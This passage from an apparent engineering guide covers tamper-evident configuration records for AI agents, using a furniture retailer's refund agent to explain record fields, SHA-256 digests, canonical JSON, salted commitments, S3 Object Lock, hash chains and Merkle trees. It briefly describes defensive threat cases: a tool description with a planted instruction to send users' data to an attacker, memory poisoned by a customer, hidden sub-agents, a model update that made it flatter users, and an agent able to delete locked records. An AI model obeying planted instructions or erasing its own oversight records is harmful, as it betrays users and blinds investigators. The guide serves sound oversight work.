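Several fields in the tables below come from the same series. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends giving each version a number, a description of the change, an author and a reference to its test results. The operator should also mark one version as known good, because the previous version may be only an hour old and unproven. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP01 Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations* adds an owner and the expected behaviour for each prompt, and recommends keeping retired prompts for audit.

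AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* classifies each change by its technical scope and its business impact. A small technical change can have a large business impact. For example, adding a zero to the refund limit in the prompt lets the agent refund ten times as much. The same guidance warns that teams will bypass a burdensome approval process when a change is urgent, so the recorder must not depend on that process.

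### The fields

A configuration record needs the following fields.

| Field | Contents | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Its own number and the previous record's | Is a record missing? |
| Deployment | Which agent, where, and for which users | Did this setup apply to the affected customer? |
| Times | When it took effect and when the recorder wrote it | What was in force at 09:30, and did someone add the entry later? |
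| Model | The name requested and the exact version behind it | Had the model changed? |
| Model settings | Temperature, seed and reasoning effort, including defaults | Under what conditions should investigators rerun the agent? |
| System prompt | The full text, its owner and the expected behaviour | What were the agent's instructions, and what did their author intend? |
| Instruction files and memory | Which ones the agent loads, and whether it can edit them | Could the agent have changed its own instructions? |
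| Tools | Name, version, supplier and the description given to the model | What could the agent do, and how did it learn to do it? |
| Permissions | Each credential's ID and what it allows | Could the agent act without a person? |
| Guardrails | Each check, its threshold and whether it was on | Should something have stopped the action? |
| Surrounding software | The exact version | Did a code change alter what reached the model? |
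| Sub-agents | Whether the agent may create or use other agents, and which | Could another agent have done it? |
| Change record | The number of the matching entry | Who made this change, and why? |

Each part can also have a digest, a short value computed from its contents, so that a program can compare two versions quickly.

The change record covers the decision behind the new configuration.

| Field | Contents | Question that goes unanswered without it |
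|---|---|---|
| Result | The configuration record it produced | Which setup came from this change? |
| Difference | Old and new values | What exactly changed? |
| Made by | The account, and whether a person or a program used it | Who should investigators speak to? |
| Route | The normal pipeline, an administrator's console or emergency access | Did the change go through the usual checks? |
| Reason | The stated purpose, with a link to any request | What was the change for? |
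| Scope and impact | The kind of change and its expected effect on the business | Did anyone realise how serious it was? |
| Approval | Who agreed, when and on what conditions, or "none" | Did someone with authority accept it? |
| Waiver | Which rule it suspended, who signed it and until when, or "none" | Was the missing approval allowed? |
| Tests and attestations | Results, and who vouched for them | Did anyone check the effect first? |
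| Version to restore | The last configuration known to be good | What should staff go back to? |

Here are the retailer's records 5 and 6 in full, except for the digests:

| Field | Record 5 | Record 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 5, after 4 | 6, after 5 |
| Deployment | Refund agent, live site, all customers | Refund agent, live site, all customers |
| In force from | 24 February 2026, 13:05:00 | 3 March 2026, 02:10:00 |
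| Written at | 24 February 2026, 13:05:02 | 3 March 2026, 02:10:02 |
| Model | Requested: larch-2-2026-01-20. Reported by provider: the same | Requested: larch-2-2026-01-20. Reported by provider: the same |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.3; medium reasoning effort; no fixed seed | Temperature 0.3; medium reasoning effort; no fixed seed |
| System prompt | "You handle refund requests for a furniture retailer. Look up the order first. Refund only items sent back within 30 days or delivered damaged. You may approve refunds of up to $200. Pass larger requests to a colleague." | "You handle refund requests for a furniture retailer. Look up the order first. Refund only items sent back within 30 days or delivered damaged. You may approve refunds of up to $2,000. Pass larger requests to a colleague." |
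| Prompt owner and expected behaviour | Customer service; staff decide all large refunds | Customer service; staff decide all large refunds |
| Instruction files and memory | None | None |
| Tools (all the retailer's own) | find_order 1.4, "Finds an order by number"; check_delivery 1.0, "Gives the delivery date"; pay_refund 2.1, "Refunds the original card" | find_order 1.4, "Finds an order by number"; check_delivery 1.0, "Gives the delivery date"; pay_refund 2.1, "Refunds the original card" |
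| Permissions | Credential 118: read orders and deliveries; pay up to $2,500 per refund | Credential 118: read orders and deliveries; pay up to $2,500 per refund |
| Guardrails | Block refunds larger than the order total: on | Block refunds larger than the order total: on |
| Surrounding software | Refund service 3.8.2 | Refund service 3.8.2 |
| Sub-agents | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Change record | 5 | 6 |

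The matching change records are shorter:

| Field | Change 5 | Change 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Configuration record 5 | Configuration record 6 |
| Difference | Temperature: 0.7 to 0.3 | Refund limit in system prompt: $200 to $2,000 |
| Made by | p.lindqvist, a person's account | d.moreau, a person's account |
| Route | Deployment pipeline | Administrator's console |
| Reason | "Similar requests get different answers" | "Returns backlog" |
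| Scope and impact | Model setting; minor | Prompt wording; none stated |
| Approval | s.adeyemi, 24 February, 12:50 | None |
| Waiver | None | None |
| Tests and attestations | 60 past requests; p.lindqvist vouched for the results | None |
| Version to restore | 4 | 5 |

The permissions and guardrails matter as much as the prompt. The payment credential allowed $2,500 per refund and no guardrail required a person's approval, so even under record 5, the $200 limit depended entirely on the model following one sentence in the prompt. In record 8, the retailer enforced the limit in software.

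### Full snapshots or differences

A full snapshot can be read on its own, and it takes little space because a prompt and its settings usually fill a few pages of text. Recording only the new limit in record 6 would have saved space, but an investigator would have to start from record 1 and apply five changes to find out what was in force at 09:30. If record 3 had gone missing, the result would include the wrong model version, possibly without any error to reveal it.

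A program can compare two snapshots to show people the changes they need to see. AWS's *Configuration bundles*, for example, describes a service in which every update creates a complete, unchangeable version linked to the one before.

A written description of a change is a poor substitute for the configuration itself. AWS's *Getting started with configuration bundles* gives the example of a shop's support agent that is too wordy. The update lowers its temperature from 0.7 to 0.5 and carries the message "Reduce verbosity: shorter prompt, lower temperature". The new prompt is in fact longer, because it adds two sentences asking for brief replies. This is presumably a harmless slip, but an investigator who had only the message would think the prompt had been shortened.

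The snapshot should include the values the software filled in as well as those the operator typed. In Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the operator of a sample coding agent supplies a name, a model, a one-line prompt and a set of tools. The system's response adds a medium reasoning effort and a permission policy of "always_allow" for the tools. A snapshot of only the operator's input would omit that policy, which could be the most important setting to know after an incident.

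A version number can't replace a snapshot of the configuration. Anthropic's *Start a session* explains how an operator can change the model, prompt or tools for one session without creating a new version of the agent. The session still refers to the version it started from, even if it ran with no system prompt. The recorder should save the configuration returned in the response, which includes these overrides. Anthropic also lets operators change tools partway through a session, which calls for another entry.

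These built-in histories are a good source for the record store but can't replace it. AWS's *Delete a configuration bundle* states that deleting a bundle removes all its versions. In AWS, the author and message are optional, and whoever submits the update supplies them. Anthropic's sample response has no field for either, although operators can add their own labels. The recorder should therefore copy each version into the record store and take the author's identity from the login system.

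### Instructions and memory that the agent edits

A setting is part of the configuration if it is in place before a task begins and shapes how the agent does it. What happens during the task is activity. A memory the agent writes during a task is therefore activity at first, but it becomes configuration if it is in place before a later task and shapes how the agent does it.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store of text documents that persists across sessions and that an agent can read and edit. Suppose the retailer adds such a store, and after a difficult conversation the refund agent writes, "Late returns are fine for sofas." The next day, the agent reads the note in another session and refunds a late sofa return. It is now following a new rule, although no employee has changed anything.

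Writing the note counts as activity, and the activity log should show what the customer said beforehand, in case the customer planted the idea. The note becomes configuration when a later session loads it at the start. A busy agent could write thousands of notes, and a full configuration record for each would make the important changes hard to find. A more practical configuration record names the memory store and the agent's access to it, and the recorder adds a short entry for each session listing the note versions that session loaded.

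On Anthropic's platform, every edit creates a version that the agent can't alter. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four possible authors: a user, an API key (a credential for programs), a service account or an agent's session. If the author is a session, the entry doesn't name the person who started it, so investigators have to look that up elsewhere. The platform guarantees to keep old versions for only 30 days, and deletes them all if someone deletes the store. The recorder should copy each version well before its 30 days are up.

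Several sessions can share one store, so a note may change during a session. The activity log then has to record what the agent read and when, and the platform logs each read.

Programs can edit memory too. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises what the agent remembers. The author field should name that process, since the engineer who scheduled it may never have seen the result. For an agent that pays out money, read-only memory is probably better because a person has to make every change to its standing instructions, although the agent learns less.

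### Tool descriptions and model names that others control

A tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn when and how to use it. If the tool belongs to another company, the agent may fetch this description from that company's server at the start of each session, so the company can change it between sessions. Ezell and colleagues warn that an innocuous-looking tool's description can contain a planted instruction, such as one to send users' data to an attacker. They want incident reports to link to archived copies of the tool's documentation from the time of the incident, and they want developers to keep any instructions the agent received for using the tool.

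A tool's description is configuration even though the operator didn't write it, while the tool's output during a task is activity. The recorder should compare each description with the last one and, if any word has changed, write a new record naming the supplier as the author. It shouldn't rely on the tool's version number, which the supplier may forget to update. An operator can keep the supplier's changes from reaching the model by giving it an approved copy of the description, though the copy may fall out of date.

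Model names can change meaning in a similar way. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes how an operator can give one version of an agent the alias "production" and later point that alias at another version, while requests keep using the same name. When a model provider does this with a model name, the operator's files don't change, so a record that lists only "GPT-4o" is the same before and after the April 2025 update that made the model flatter its users. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* advises operators to track the model version in use because providers update their models often.

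A configuration record should contain the requested model name and the exact version behind it, or "unknown" if the provider doesn't report an exact version. The version reported with each reply is activity, which the recorder can watch for changes. Only the provider knows how it trained the new version. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company in this position publish a signed reference to its own records, with a few harmless details, so that an auditor can confirm that the two sets of records match without seeing trade secrets.

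### Sub-agents created during a task

An agent can hand part of its work to sub-agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warned that each sub-agent could malfunction or be attacked, and that no method existed for telling when an agent had created one. Some platforms can now list them. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* distinguishes predefined agents, which the operator has saved and listed in advance, from inline agents, which an agent defines mid-task and the platform doesn't save. Both kinds share the main agent's files and credentials. With the newest settings, inline agents are on unless the operator turns them off.

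The configuration record should state whether the agent may use sub-agents and include the saved definitions and version numbers of any predefined ones. The instructions that an agent writes for an inline sub-agent belong in the activity log, because they didn't exist when the task began. The log must keep them in full, since there may be no other copy. The retailer avoided the need to log these instructions by banning sub-agents, but that setting covers only the platform's own feature. An agent that can reach another company's model with its own key could still start a sub-agent that appears in neither record.

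### Secrets

An agent's configuration includes its passwords and keys, but the record must not contain them. Many people may read the record over the years, and nobody can edit a password out of an append-only store. The record needs only each credential's ID, what it allows and when it expires. Anthropic handles sessions this way, with requests that refer to a separate credential store, called a vault, by its ID.

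Secrets also turn up where they don't belong, such as in a system prompt where an engineer has pasted a key. The recorder should scan the text before saving it, replace anything that looks like a key with a labelled marker, and note the replacement, because the saved prompt no longer matches the original. If a key is saved anyway, the operator should cancel the key immediately and leave the record unchanged.

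A configuration record should identify the credential the agent held, while each use of that credential counts as activity. Replacing a key requires a new record even if the new key gives the same access. If a thief later uses the old key, investigators can use its ID to distinguish the thief's actions from the agent's.

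## Hashing the system prompt and the rest of the configuration

The system prompts in records 5 and 6 of the refund agent differ by only a comma and a zero, which a reader could miss. A program can detect the difference by comparing the prompts' digests. Digests also let an investigator check that a prompt the retailer hands over in May is the one its recorder saved in March.

### What a hash function does

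A hash function turns a text or file of almost any size into a digest of fixed size. SHA-256, a sensible default for configuration records, produces a digest of 256 bits (32 bytes), which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. It pads the input, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a running value in 64 steps. The final value is the digest. The calculation uses no secret key or randomness, so anyone who hashes the same bytes gets the same digest.

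According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), which specifies SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a text that matches a given digest, or two different texts with the same digest. Any change to a text will, with very high probability, change its digest.

These guarantees stop two kinds of fraud. An employee who wants to replace a prompt after the recorder has saved its digest needs a second text with the same digest, which would take about 2^256 attempts to find by brute force. A dishonest operator might instead try to prepare two prompts with the same digest (a collision), record the digest, and later produce whichever prompt suits it. Finding a collision takes far fewer attempts, about 2^128, because the operator can choose both texts, but that is still far more than any computer can make.

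### Attacks on hash functions

Shortcuts can make collisions much easier to find. In February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam disclosed the first practical method of finding them in SHA-1, an older hash function. The Hacker News reported their example, two rental agreements with different rents but the same digest. A retailer could try the same with two prompts that set different refund limits, though a plain-text prompt has fewer places than a PDF to hide the odd-looking bytes the attack needs. NIST plans to finish phasing out SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

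SHA-256 still has a wide safety margin. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents practical collisions for a version reduced to 35 of the 64 steps, and theoretical attacks on up to 37. The previous practical record was 31 steps, and *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* described that result as far from threatening the full function.

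Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced in December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement named no algorithm, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from recent advice from the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably affected. Systems use these curves to agree on keys and to sign data, and SHA-256 doesn't depend on them. The companies also said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards is a signature method built entirely on hash functions, so this is indirect good news for digests. However, an operator that signs its records with an elliptic curve should plan to replace those signatures.

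To be able to change hash functions later, the operator should write the function's name beside every digest. If SHA-256 begins to weaken, the operator can rehash every stored text with a stronger function and add the new digests to the record while the old ones are still sound. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) uses SHA-512 as a cautious choice for long-lived records, though it notes that NIST still approves SHA-256. A SHA-512 digest takes 64 bytes instead of 32.

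### Template, variables and resolved prompt

Many system prompts are templates with variables that software fills in for each request. The refund agent needs the date to apply its 30-day rule, so suppose its prompt also ends with the line "Today is {date}." The refund service replaces {date} with the current date before sending the prompt to the model. The exact text that the model receives is called the resolved prompt.

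If the recorder hashed only the resolved prompt, the digest would change every midnight. The table shows what the recorder would have logged around the night of the change. T200 and T2000 are the digests of the templates with the $200 and $2,000 limits, and R1 to R4 are the digests of the resolved prompts.

| Time (UTC) | Template digest | Date filled in | Resolved prompt digest |
|---|---|---|---|
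| Monday 2 March, 09:30 | T200 | 2 March 2026 | R1 |
| Tuesday 3 March, 01:00 | T200 | 3 March 2026 | R2 |
| Tuesday 3 March, 09:30 | T2000 | 3 March 2026 | R3 |
| Wednesday 4 March, 09:30 | T200 | 4 March 2026 | R4 |

The digest of the resolved prompt changes every day, so an investigator comparing those digests could not tell that the template was edited on Tuesday. The template digest changes only when someone edits the template, so the investigator could use it to identify Tuesday's edit.

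A template digest alone can also miss a change. If the template had read "You may approve refunds of up to {limit}" and the service had taken the limit from a settings page, raising it to $2,000 would not have changed the template or its digest. Values that the operator sets, such as a limit, therefore belong in the configuration record with their own digest, while values that come from the clock or the customer belong in the activity log.

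The log should also contain the digest of each resolved prompt. An investigator can then fill in the template with the recorded values, hash the result and compare it with the logged digest. If the two digests differ, either a record is wrong or the software changed the text in a way that the template and values don't explain. The software update behind the Grok incident of July 2025 would probably have caused such a mismatch.

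### Canonical form

A hash function works on bytes, and the same text can be stored as different bytes. Windows programs traditionally end each line with a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux programs use only a line feed. If an engineer opens a prompt in a Windows editor and saves it without typing anything, the prompt's digest may change.

Accented letters cause similar trouble. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows the "é" in "décor" to be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions look identical on a screen, but in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the first takes two bytes (c3 a9) and the second takes three (65 cc 81).

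Settings stored as JSON, a common text format for structured data, can vary even more. These two lines mean the same thing to a program:

```
{"temperature": 0.30, "effort": "medium"}
{"effort":"medium","temperature":0.3}
```

The remedy is a canonical form, one agreed way of writing data as bytes. Brömme points out that without it, two systems may hash different bytes for what they both treat as the same event. An auditor would then see a mismatch that looks like tampering.

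*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines rules for writing JSON in a consistent format. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it. The rules remove the spaces between items, sort the names of settings at every level, and give each number a single format, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. The result is encoded in UTF-8. Under these rules, both lines above would become the second one.

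The scheme does not change the text inside quotation marks, so prompts with Windows and Linux line endings still get different digests, as do the two versions of "décor". The operator has to settle both before hashing, preferably when someone saves the template. If the recorder tidied the text only for hashing while the service sent the untidied version, the digest would describe a prompt that the model never received. For the same reason, the recorder should hash a resolved prompt exactly as sent.

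Rundgren and colleagues also keep lists in their original order, so the refund agent's three tools would produce a different digest if the software listed them in another order. This is probably the right behavior, because the model reads the tools in the order listed and might respond differently to a different order.

A canonical form can also hide a real difference. The scheme treats numbers as most web browsers do, which is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. A random seed of 9007199254740993 would be rounded to 9007199254740992 before hashing, so configurations with these two seeds would get the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such large numbers as quoted text. They also forbid repeating a name within an object, because one program might read a file with two entries for "limit" as $200 and another as $2,000.

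CBOR, a compact binary format, has its own deterministic version. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, chose it for a system that logs agents' actions because they regarded number formats, the order of names and Unicode as weak points of JSON. The rules they cite cover the order of names and the encoding of numbers, but they wouldn't make the two versions of "décor" identical, so the operator still has to settle the spelling first. CBOR suits a log that only programs handle, but canonical JSON is probably more convenient for configuration records, which people will want to open and read.

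### The refund agent's manifest

A manifest is a list of all the parts of a configuration, each with its digest. To build one for the refund agent, the recorder writes each part in canonical form, hashes it and enters the digest under the part's name. With letters standing for the digests, the manifest for record 6 looks like this (the line breaks are only for display):

```
{"guardrails":"G1","hash":"SHA-256","memory":"N",
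"model":"M","permissions":"C","prompt":"T2000",
"software":"S","sub_agents":"A","tools":"L"}
```

The recorder then hashes the manifest to produce K6, a single digest for the whole configuration. A change to any part of the configuration changes K6.

Hashing all the parts as one long text would be simpler but less safe. If the prompt came just before the tool descriptions, someone could move a sentence from the end of the prompt to the start of the first description without changing the combined text or its digest. The manifest prevents this because each part has its own name and digest.

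The manifest should leave out the record's number, its times and the name of the deployment. Those details belong in the record, where a chain of digests can protect them, but they would give every manifest a different digest even when the configuration was the same. Without them, the last four records compare as follows:

| Part | Record 5 | Record 6 | Record 7 | Record 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
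| System prompt template | T200 | T2000 | T200 | T200 |
| Guardrails | G1 | G1 | G1 | G2 |
| Model name and settings | M | M | M | M |
| Tools | L | L | L | L |
| Permissions | C | C | C | C |
| Surrounding software | S | S | S | S |
| Instruction files and memory | N | N | N | N |
| Sub-agents | A | A | A | A |
| **Whole configuration** | **K5** | **K6** | **K5** | **K8** |

Record 7 has the same digest as record 5, so the retailer restored the earlier configuration exactly. An investigator who sees that K5 and K6 differ can look down the column, find that only the prompt changed, and read the two prompts. The retailer can also compare the digests of its test and live sites. If they match, the live site is running the configuration that the retailer tested.

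S can cover the refund service's program files because the retailer has them, but M covers only the model's name, reported version and settings because the provider keeps the model itself. If the provider changed the model without changing its reported version, M would stay the same. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid this problem by hashing the model's files. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly record digests of the agent's program, the code around its tools, and any skills or packages it has loaded.

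### Reading a match or a mismatch

If a prompt matches a recorded digest, it is byte for byte the text that someone hashed. The match is strong evidence that nobody edited the text later, but Brömme warns that it doesn't show who wrote the text, whether anyone authorised it, or whether it is true or correct. The $2,000 prompt matches T2000, although nobody approved it.

A match doesn't show that the agent used the prompt either. Someone could give the recorder a harmless prompt while the agent runs on a different one, and the harmless prompt would still match the recorded digest. Showing which prompt the model received requires separate evidence.

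Matching configurations do not guarantee the same behaviour either. On the evening of 3 March, the refund agent was back on Monday's configuration, but its replies vary, so it could have treated the same request differently.

A mismatch shows that at least one byte differs. The change could be an extra space at the end of a line or the removal of the 30-day rule, and staff can't tell which from the digests, because a trivial edit changes them as thoroughly as a serious one. An operator that sends an alert for every new digest should therefore include the two texts with the differences marked, or staff will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

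### Keeping the text and storing it once

Nobody can turn a digest back into the text. If xAI had published a digest of Grok's prompt every day in May 2025, outsiders could have seen that the prompt changed on the 14th and could have checked any text xAI released later against the digests. They still wouldn't have learned from the digests what the changed prompt said. The operator therefore has to keep the full text of every template as well as its digest.

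Bindschaedler and colleagues store the contents of each event separately from the short entry that holds its digest. An auditor who receives the contents can hash them and compare the result with the digest in the entry. They acknowledge that someone must still arrange for the contents to remain available, because publishing a digest does not preserve the contents.

The recorder can store each text in a file named after its digest. When it receives a template, it hashes the text and saves it if no file with that name exists. It then puts the digest in the new record. The refund agent's eight records need only three templates: one for records 1 to 3, one for records 4, 5, 7 and 8, and one for record 6. Anyone who retrieves a file can hash it again to check that it still matches its name. But losing one file can damage several records, so each text needs a backup.

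This method saves a great deal of space at scale. Suppose an operator handles a million requests a day with a 10-kilobyte prompt:

| What the operator stores for each request | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt (10 kilobytes) | 10 gigabytes | 3.65 terabytes |
| Its digest (32 bytes) | 32 megabytes | 11.7 gigabytes |

Digests take about 300 times less space than full prompts, and the operator adds only 10 kilobytes for each distinct prompt. If only the date varies, the operator stores one new text a day. But if the prompt includes the customer's name, almost every resolved prompt is different, and storing each distinct text once saves almost nothing. The operator can instead store the template once, log the values filled in for each request, and rebuild a resolved prompt when someone needs it. Comparing the rebuilt prompt's digest with the logged one then confirms that the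 text is exact.

Hashing also takes little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype typically adds 48 microseconds to each event, including linking and grouping the digests. At that rate, a million events would add 48 seconds of delay.

### Guessing a hidden text from its digest

An operator may want to give outsiders digests of its prompts while keeping the prompts secret. This is safe only if nobody can guess the text. Although a digest can't be reversed to recover the prompt, anyone who has it can hash a guess and see whether it matches.

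Suppose a former employee of the retailer knows the wording of the template but not the current refund limit, which is a whole number of dollars up to $10,000. The limit would be useful to a fraudster because the agent passes any larger request to a person. The former employee writes a program that inserts $1 into the template, hashes the result and compares it with the published digest, then tries $2, and so on. The program will find the limit in at most 10,000 trials, which take an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second. A longer digest wouldn't help, because the number of possible limits would be the same.

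The retailer can prevent this by hashing the text together with a random secret value, called a salt:

`published value = SHA-256(salt followed by template)`

With a salt of 32 random bytes, the former employee would have to guess the salt as well as the limit, and there are 2^256 possible salts for each of the 10,000 limits. The published value is a commitment, which ties the retailer to one text without revealing it. If an investigator later asks for the prompt, the retailer hands over the template and the salt, and the investigator hashes them together and compares the result with the published value. The retailer can't substitute a prompt with a $200 limit, because it would have to find another salt and template with the same digest. The salt should have a fixed length so nobody can argue about where it ends and the template begins.

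Each commitment needs a fresh salt. If the retailer used one salt for records 5 and 6 and then revealed record 5 to settle a dispute, anyone who saw the salt could again work out the limit in record 6 by guessing. Separate salts for each part of the manifest would also let the retailer show an auditor its guardrails without exposing the prompt to guessing.

Brömme recommends keeping sensitive prompts in the organisation's own storage and giving outside systems "only hashes or other cryptographic commitments". If someone might guess the text, a salted commitment is much safer than a plain hash. The same applies to resolved prompts, where the unknown part may be a customer's name or postcode.

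Salted values can't replace ordinary digests inside the record store. Salting gives the same template a different value each time, so the recorder couldn't use the value to find a saved copy, and records 5 and 7 would no longer match. The operator should use ordinary digests internally, where access is already limited, and release only salted commitments. It must keep each salt as carefully as the text it belongs to, because without the salt it can't prove that the text matches the published value.

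## Append-only storage and checkpoints held by outsiders

A digest lets an investigator check a prompt against the record, but it doesn't help if someone has rewritten the record too. To guard against this, an operator can keep the entries in a store that prevents changes and deletions, or link the entries so that any change creates a mismatch other people can find.

Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can show afterwards that log entries are missing, but it cannot stop someone from deleting them. Preventing deletion requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD-ROM or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

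### Write-once storage

Cloud companies now offer write-once storage as a setting. Amazon's storage service, S3, has a feature called Object Lock, which AWS describes in *Locking objects with Object Lock*. The recorder saves record 6 as a file with an end date, such as 3 March 2033. Until then, S3 blocks any request to overwrite or permanently delete that version of the file. If someone saves a different file under the same name, S3 keeps both versions.

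How much protection this gives depends on the type of lock:

| Type of lock | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|
| Governance mode | Any user with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, short of closing the whole account |
| Legal hold (has no end date) | Any user with permission to place holds |

In governance mode, a user with the bypass permission must state in each request that they want to override the lock. But S3's web console adds that statement automatically, so an administrator with the permission can delete record 6 as easily as any other file. Compliance mode has no bypass permission, so even the root user, who controls everything else in the account, can't delete the file or shorten the retention period. A legal hold is useful once an investigation starts because it keeps records past their end dates, but it is poor protection against a suspect who has permission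 to remove it.

Compliance mode suits configuration records, since nobody needs to change an entry. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first, which is sensible because a mistake in compliance mode lasts for the whole retention period.

Someone who controlled the recorder could still get around a compliance lock by saving record 6 with a one-day lock and deleting it on 4 March, because a period set on one file overrides the store's default. The operator can prevent this with a rule that sets a minimum period. An ordinary delete request, which names the file but not a version, can also hide a locked file. The request appears to succeed, but S3 keeps the locked version, puts a "delete marker" on top of it, and from then on mostly behaves as if the file had gone. Investigators should therefore ask for a list of every version.

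A locked file can also become unreadable. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that the lock does not protect the encryption key. If the retailer encrypts its records with its own key and an administrator deletes that key, the records will remain but no one will be able to read them. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the deletion takes effect after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which someone can cancel it. The operator should alert people outside the team that manages the keys to any deletion request. Alternatively, it can leave encryption to S3, which by default uses keys that customers can't delete.

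Closing the account defeats the lock completely, because AWS deletes a closed account's content after 90 days. Until then, nobody can read the content without reopening the account, which involves contacting AWS and paying any outstanding bill. For a standalone account, only the root user can request closure, and only through the website. If the account belongs to a company's group of accounts, an administrator of the master account can also close it, and a program can make the request. An agent with the master account's credentials could therefore start the deletion of every locked record in the group. AWS limits how many accounts a company can close in 30 days, but the limit is never lower than ten.

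The remedy is to keep a second copy in another store, which could be in an account that the retailer's auditor owns. S3 can automatically copy locked files there, along with the dates their locks expire. The copies arrive with a delay, so a file might not have reached the second store when someone attacks the first.

Write-once storage protects records well against an intruder, a careless administrator or an agent, but it gives less assurance to an outsider who distrusts the operator. The retailer could keep two locked stores with different histories and show whichever suited it, and a customer's bank that received exported files could not tell where they came from. To convince the bank, the retailer needs evidence that the bank can check for itself.

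### A hash chain over the eight refund records

A hash chain links each record to the one before it by this rule:

`c_i = H(c_(i-1) || r_i)`

r_i is configuration record i together with its change record, in canonical form. H is the hash function, and || means "followed by". The recorder stores the result, c_i, beside the record as a link in the chain. The chain starts from an agreed value, c_0, such as 32 zero bytes. For the refund agent, c_1 covers record 1, c_2 covers records 1 and 2, and c_8 covers all eight.

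Suppose an employee edits record 6 so that the refund limit reads $200. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the beginning will get the wrong value at record 6 and at every later record, because each value feeds into the next calculation. In the table, x6, x7 and x8 are the new values.

| Record | Link in the store | Link recomputed after the edit | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | c1 to c5 | c1 to c5 | Yes |
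| 6 | c6 | x6 | No |
| 7 | c7 | x7 | No |
| 8 | c8 | x8 | No |

The first mismatch in the chain shows where to look. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and records its decisions in a chain of this kind. When the gateway checks the chain, it reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry.

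But an employee who controls the whole store can calculate three new hashes and replace c6, c7 and c8 with x6, x7 and x8, and the altered chain then passes verification. Kodathala accepts this limit and recommends keeping a copy of the latest link somewhere else, such as a locked store.

A careful forger would probably remove records 6 and 7 rather than edit record 6. Record 7 restored the configuration of record 5, so the history would look natural without them. The forger could then renumber record 8 as record 6, change its references to match and recompute one link. The resulting chain would have six entries, no gaps and no sign that the limit had ever been $2,000.

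### Deleted endings and conflicting histories

Deleting the latest entries is even easier because it requires no recalculation, and nothing in a chain shows where it should end. At noon on 3 March, the store held seven records. If someone had deleted records 6 and 7 then, the chain would have ended at c5, and every remaining link would still have been correct.

The operator can also keep both versions. The retailer might show the full history to its insurer, to support a claim for an employee's misconduct, and the shortened history to a bank that is disputing the refund. The insurer and the bank could each check every link and find nothing wrong. They would discover the conflict only by comparing c8, the last link of the full chain, with the last link of the shorter one.

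Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for cases where nobody trusts the party that keeps it. Whenever the logger adds an entry, it signs and publishes a digest of the whole log. The people who submitted the entry pass this digest to auditors, who exchange digests with one another. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They stress that the auditors have to keep checking, because a logger that knows nobody will examine a digest can tamper with the entries that digest covers.

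Auditors who make frequent checks need a quick method. With a hash chain, the bank would need data on every entry after record 6 to confirm that c8 covers record 6. This is easy with eight records, but Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one event was present in a chain of 80 million might require 800 megabytes of data, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each entry, then hashing the digests in pairs, level by level, until one digest is left. In the tree for the refund agent, h6 is the digest of record 6, h56 is the digest of h5 followed by h6, and so on.

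```
                      top
              /                 \
          h1234                 h5678
         /     \               /     \
      h12       h34         h56       h78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Changing a record changes its digest and every digest on the path above it, including the one at the top, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the "tree head hash".

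Suppose the bank already has the top digest from a source it trusts. To prove that record 6 is one of the eight, the retailer gives the bank the record and three digests: h5, h78 and h1234. The bank then makes four calculations:

1. It hashes record 6 to get h6.
2. It hashes h5 followed by h6 to get h56.
3. It hashes h56 followed by h78 to get h5678.
4. It hashes h1234 followed by h5678 and compares the result with the top digest.

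If the two match, the record is in the tree exactly as shown.

Each extra digest in the proof doubles the number of records it can cover. Three digests are enough for eight records and 20 for 1,048,576, so a proof for one record among a million takes 640 bytes.

The proof also gives the bank h5, the digest of record 5, which is nearly identical to record 6. The retailer should salt each record before hashing it so that the bank can't work out record 5 by hashing guesses and comparing them with h5.

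The retailer hardly needs a tree for speed, since its auditor could read all eight records. The tree still lets the retailer show the bank one record without revealing the rest, and it makes sharing one log practical for thousands of operators.

### Proving that a log has only grown

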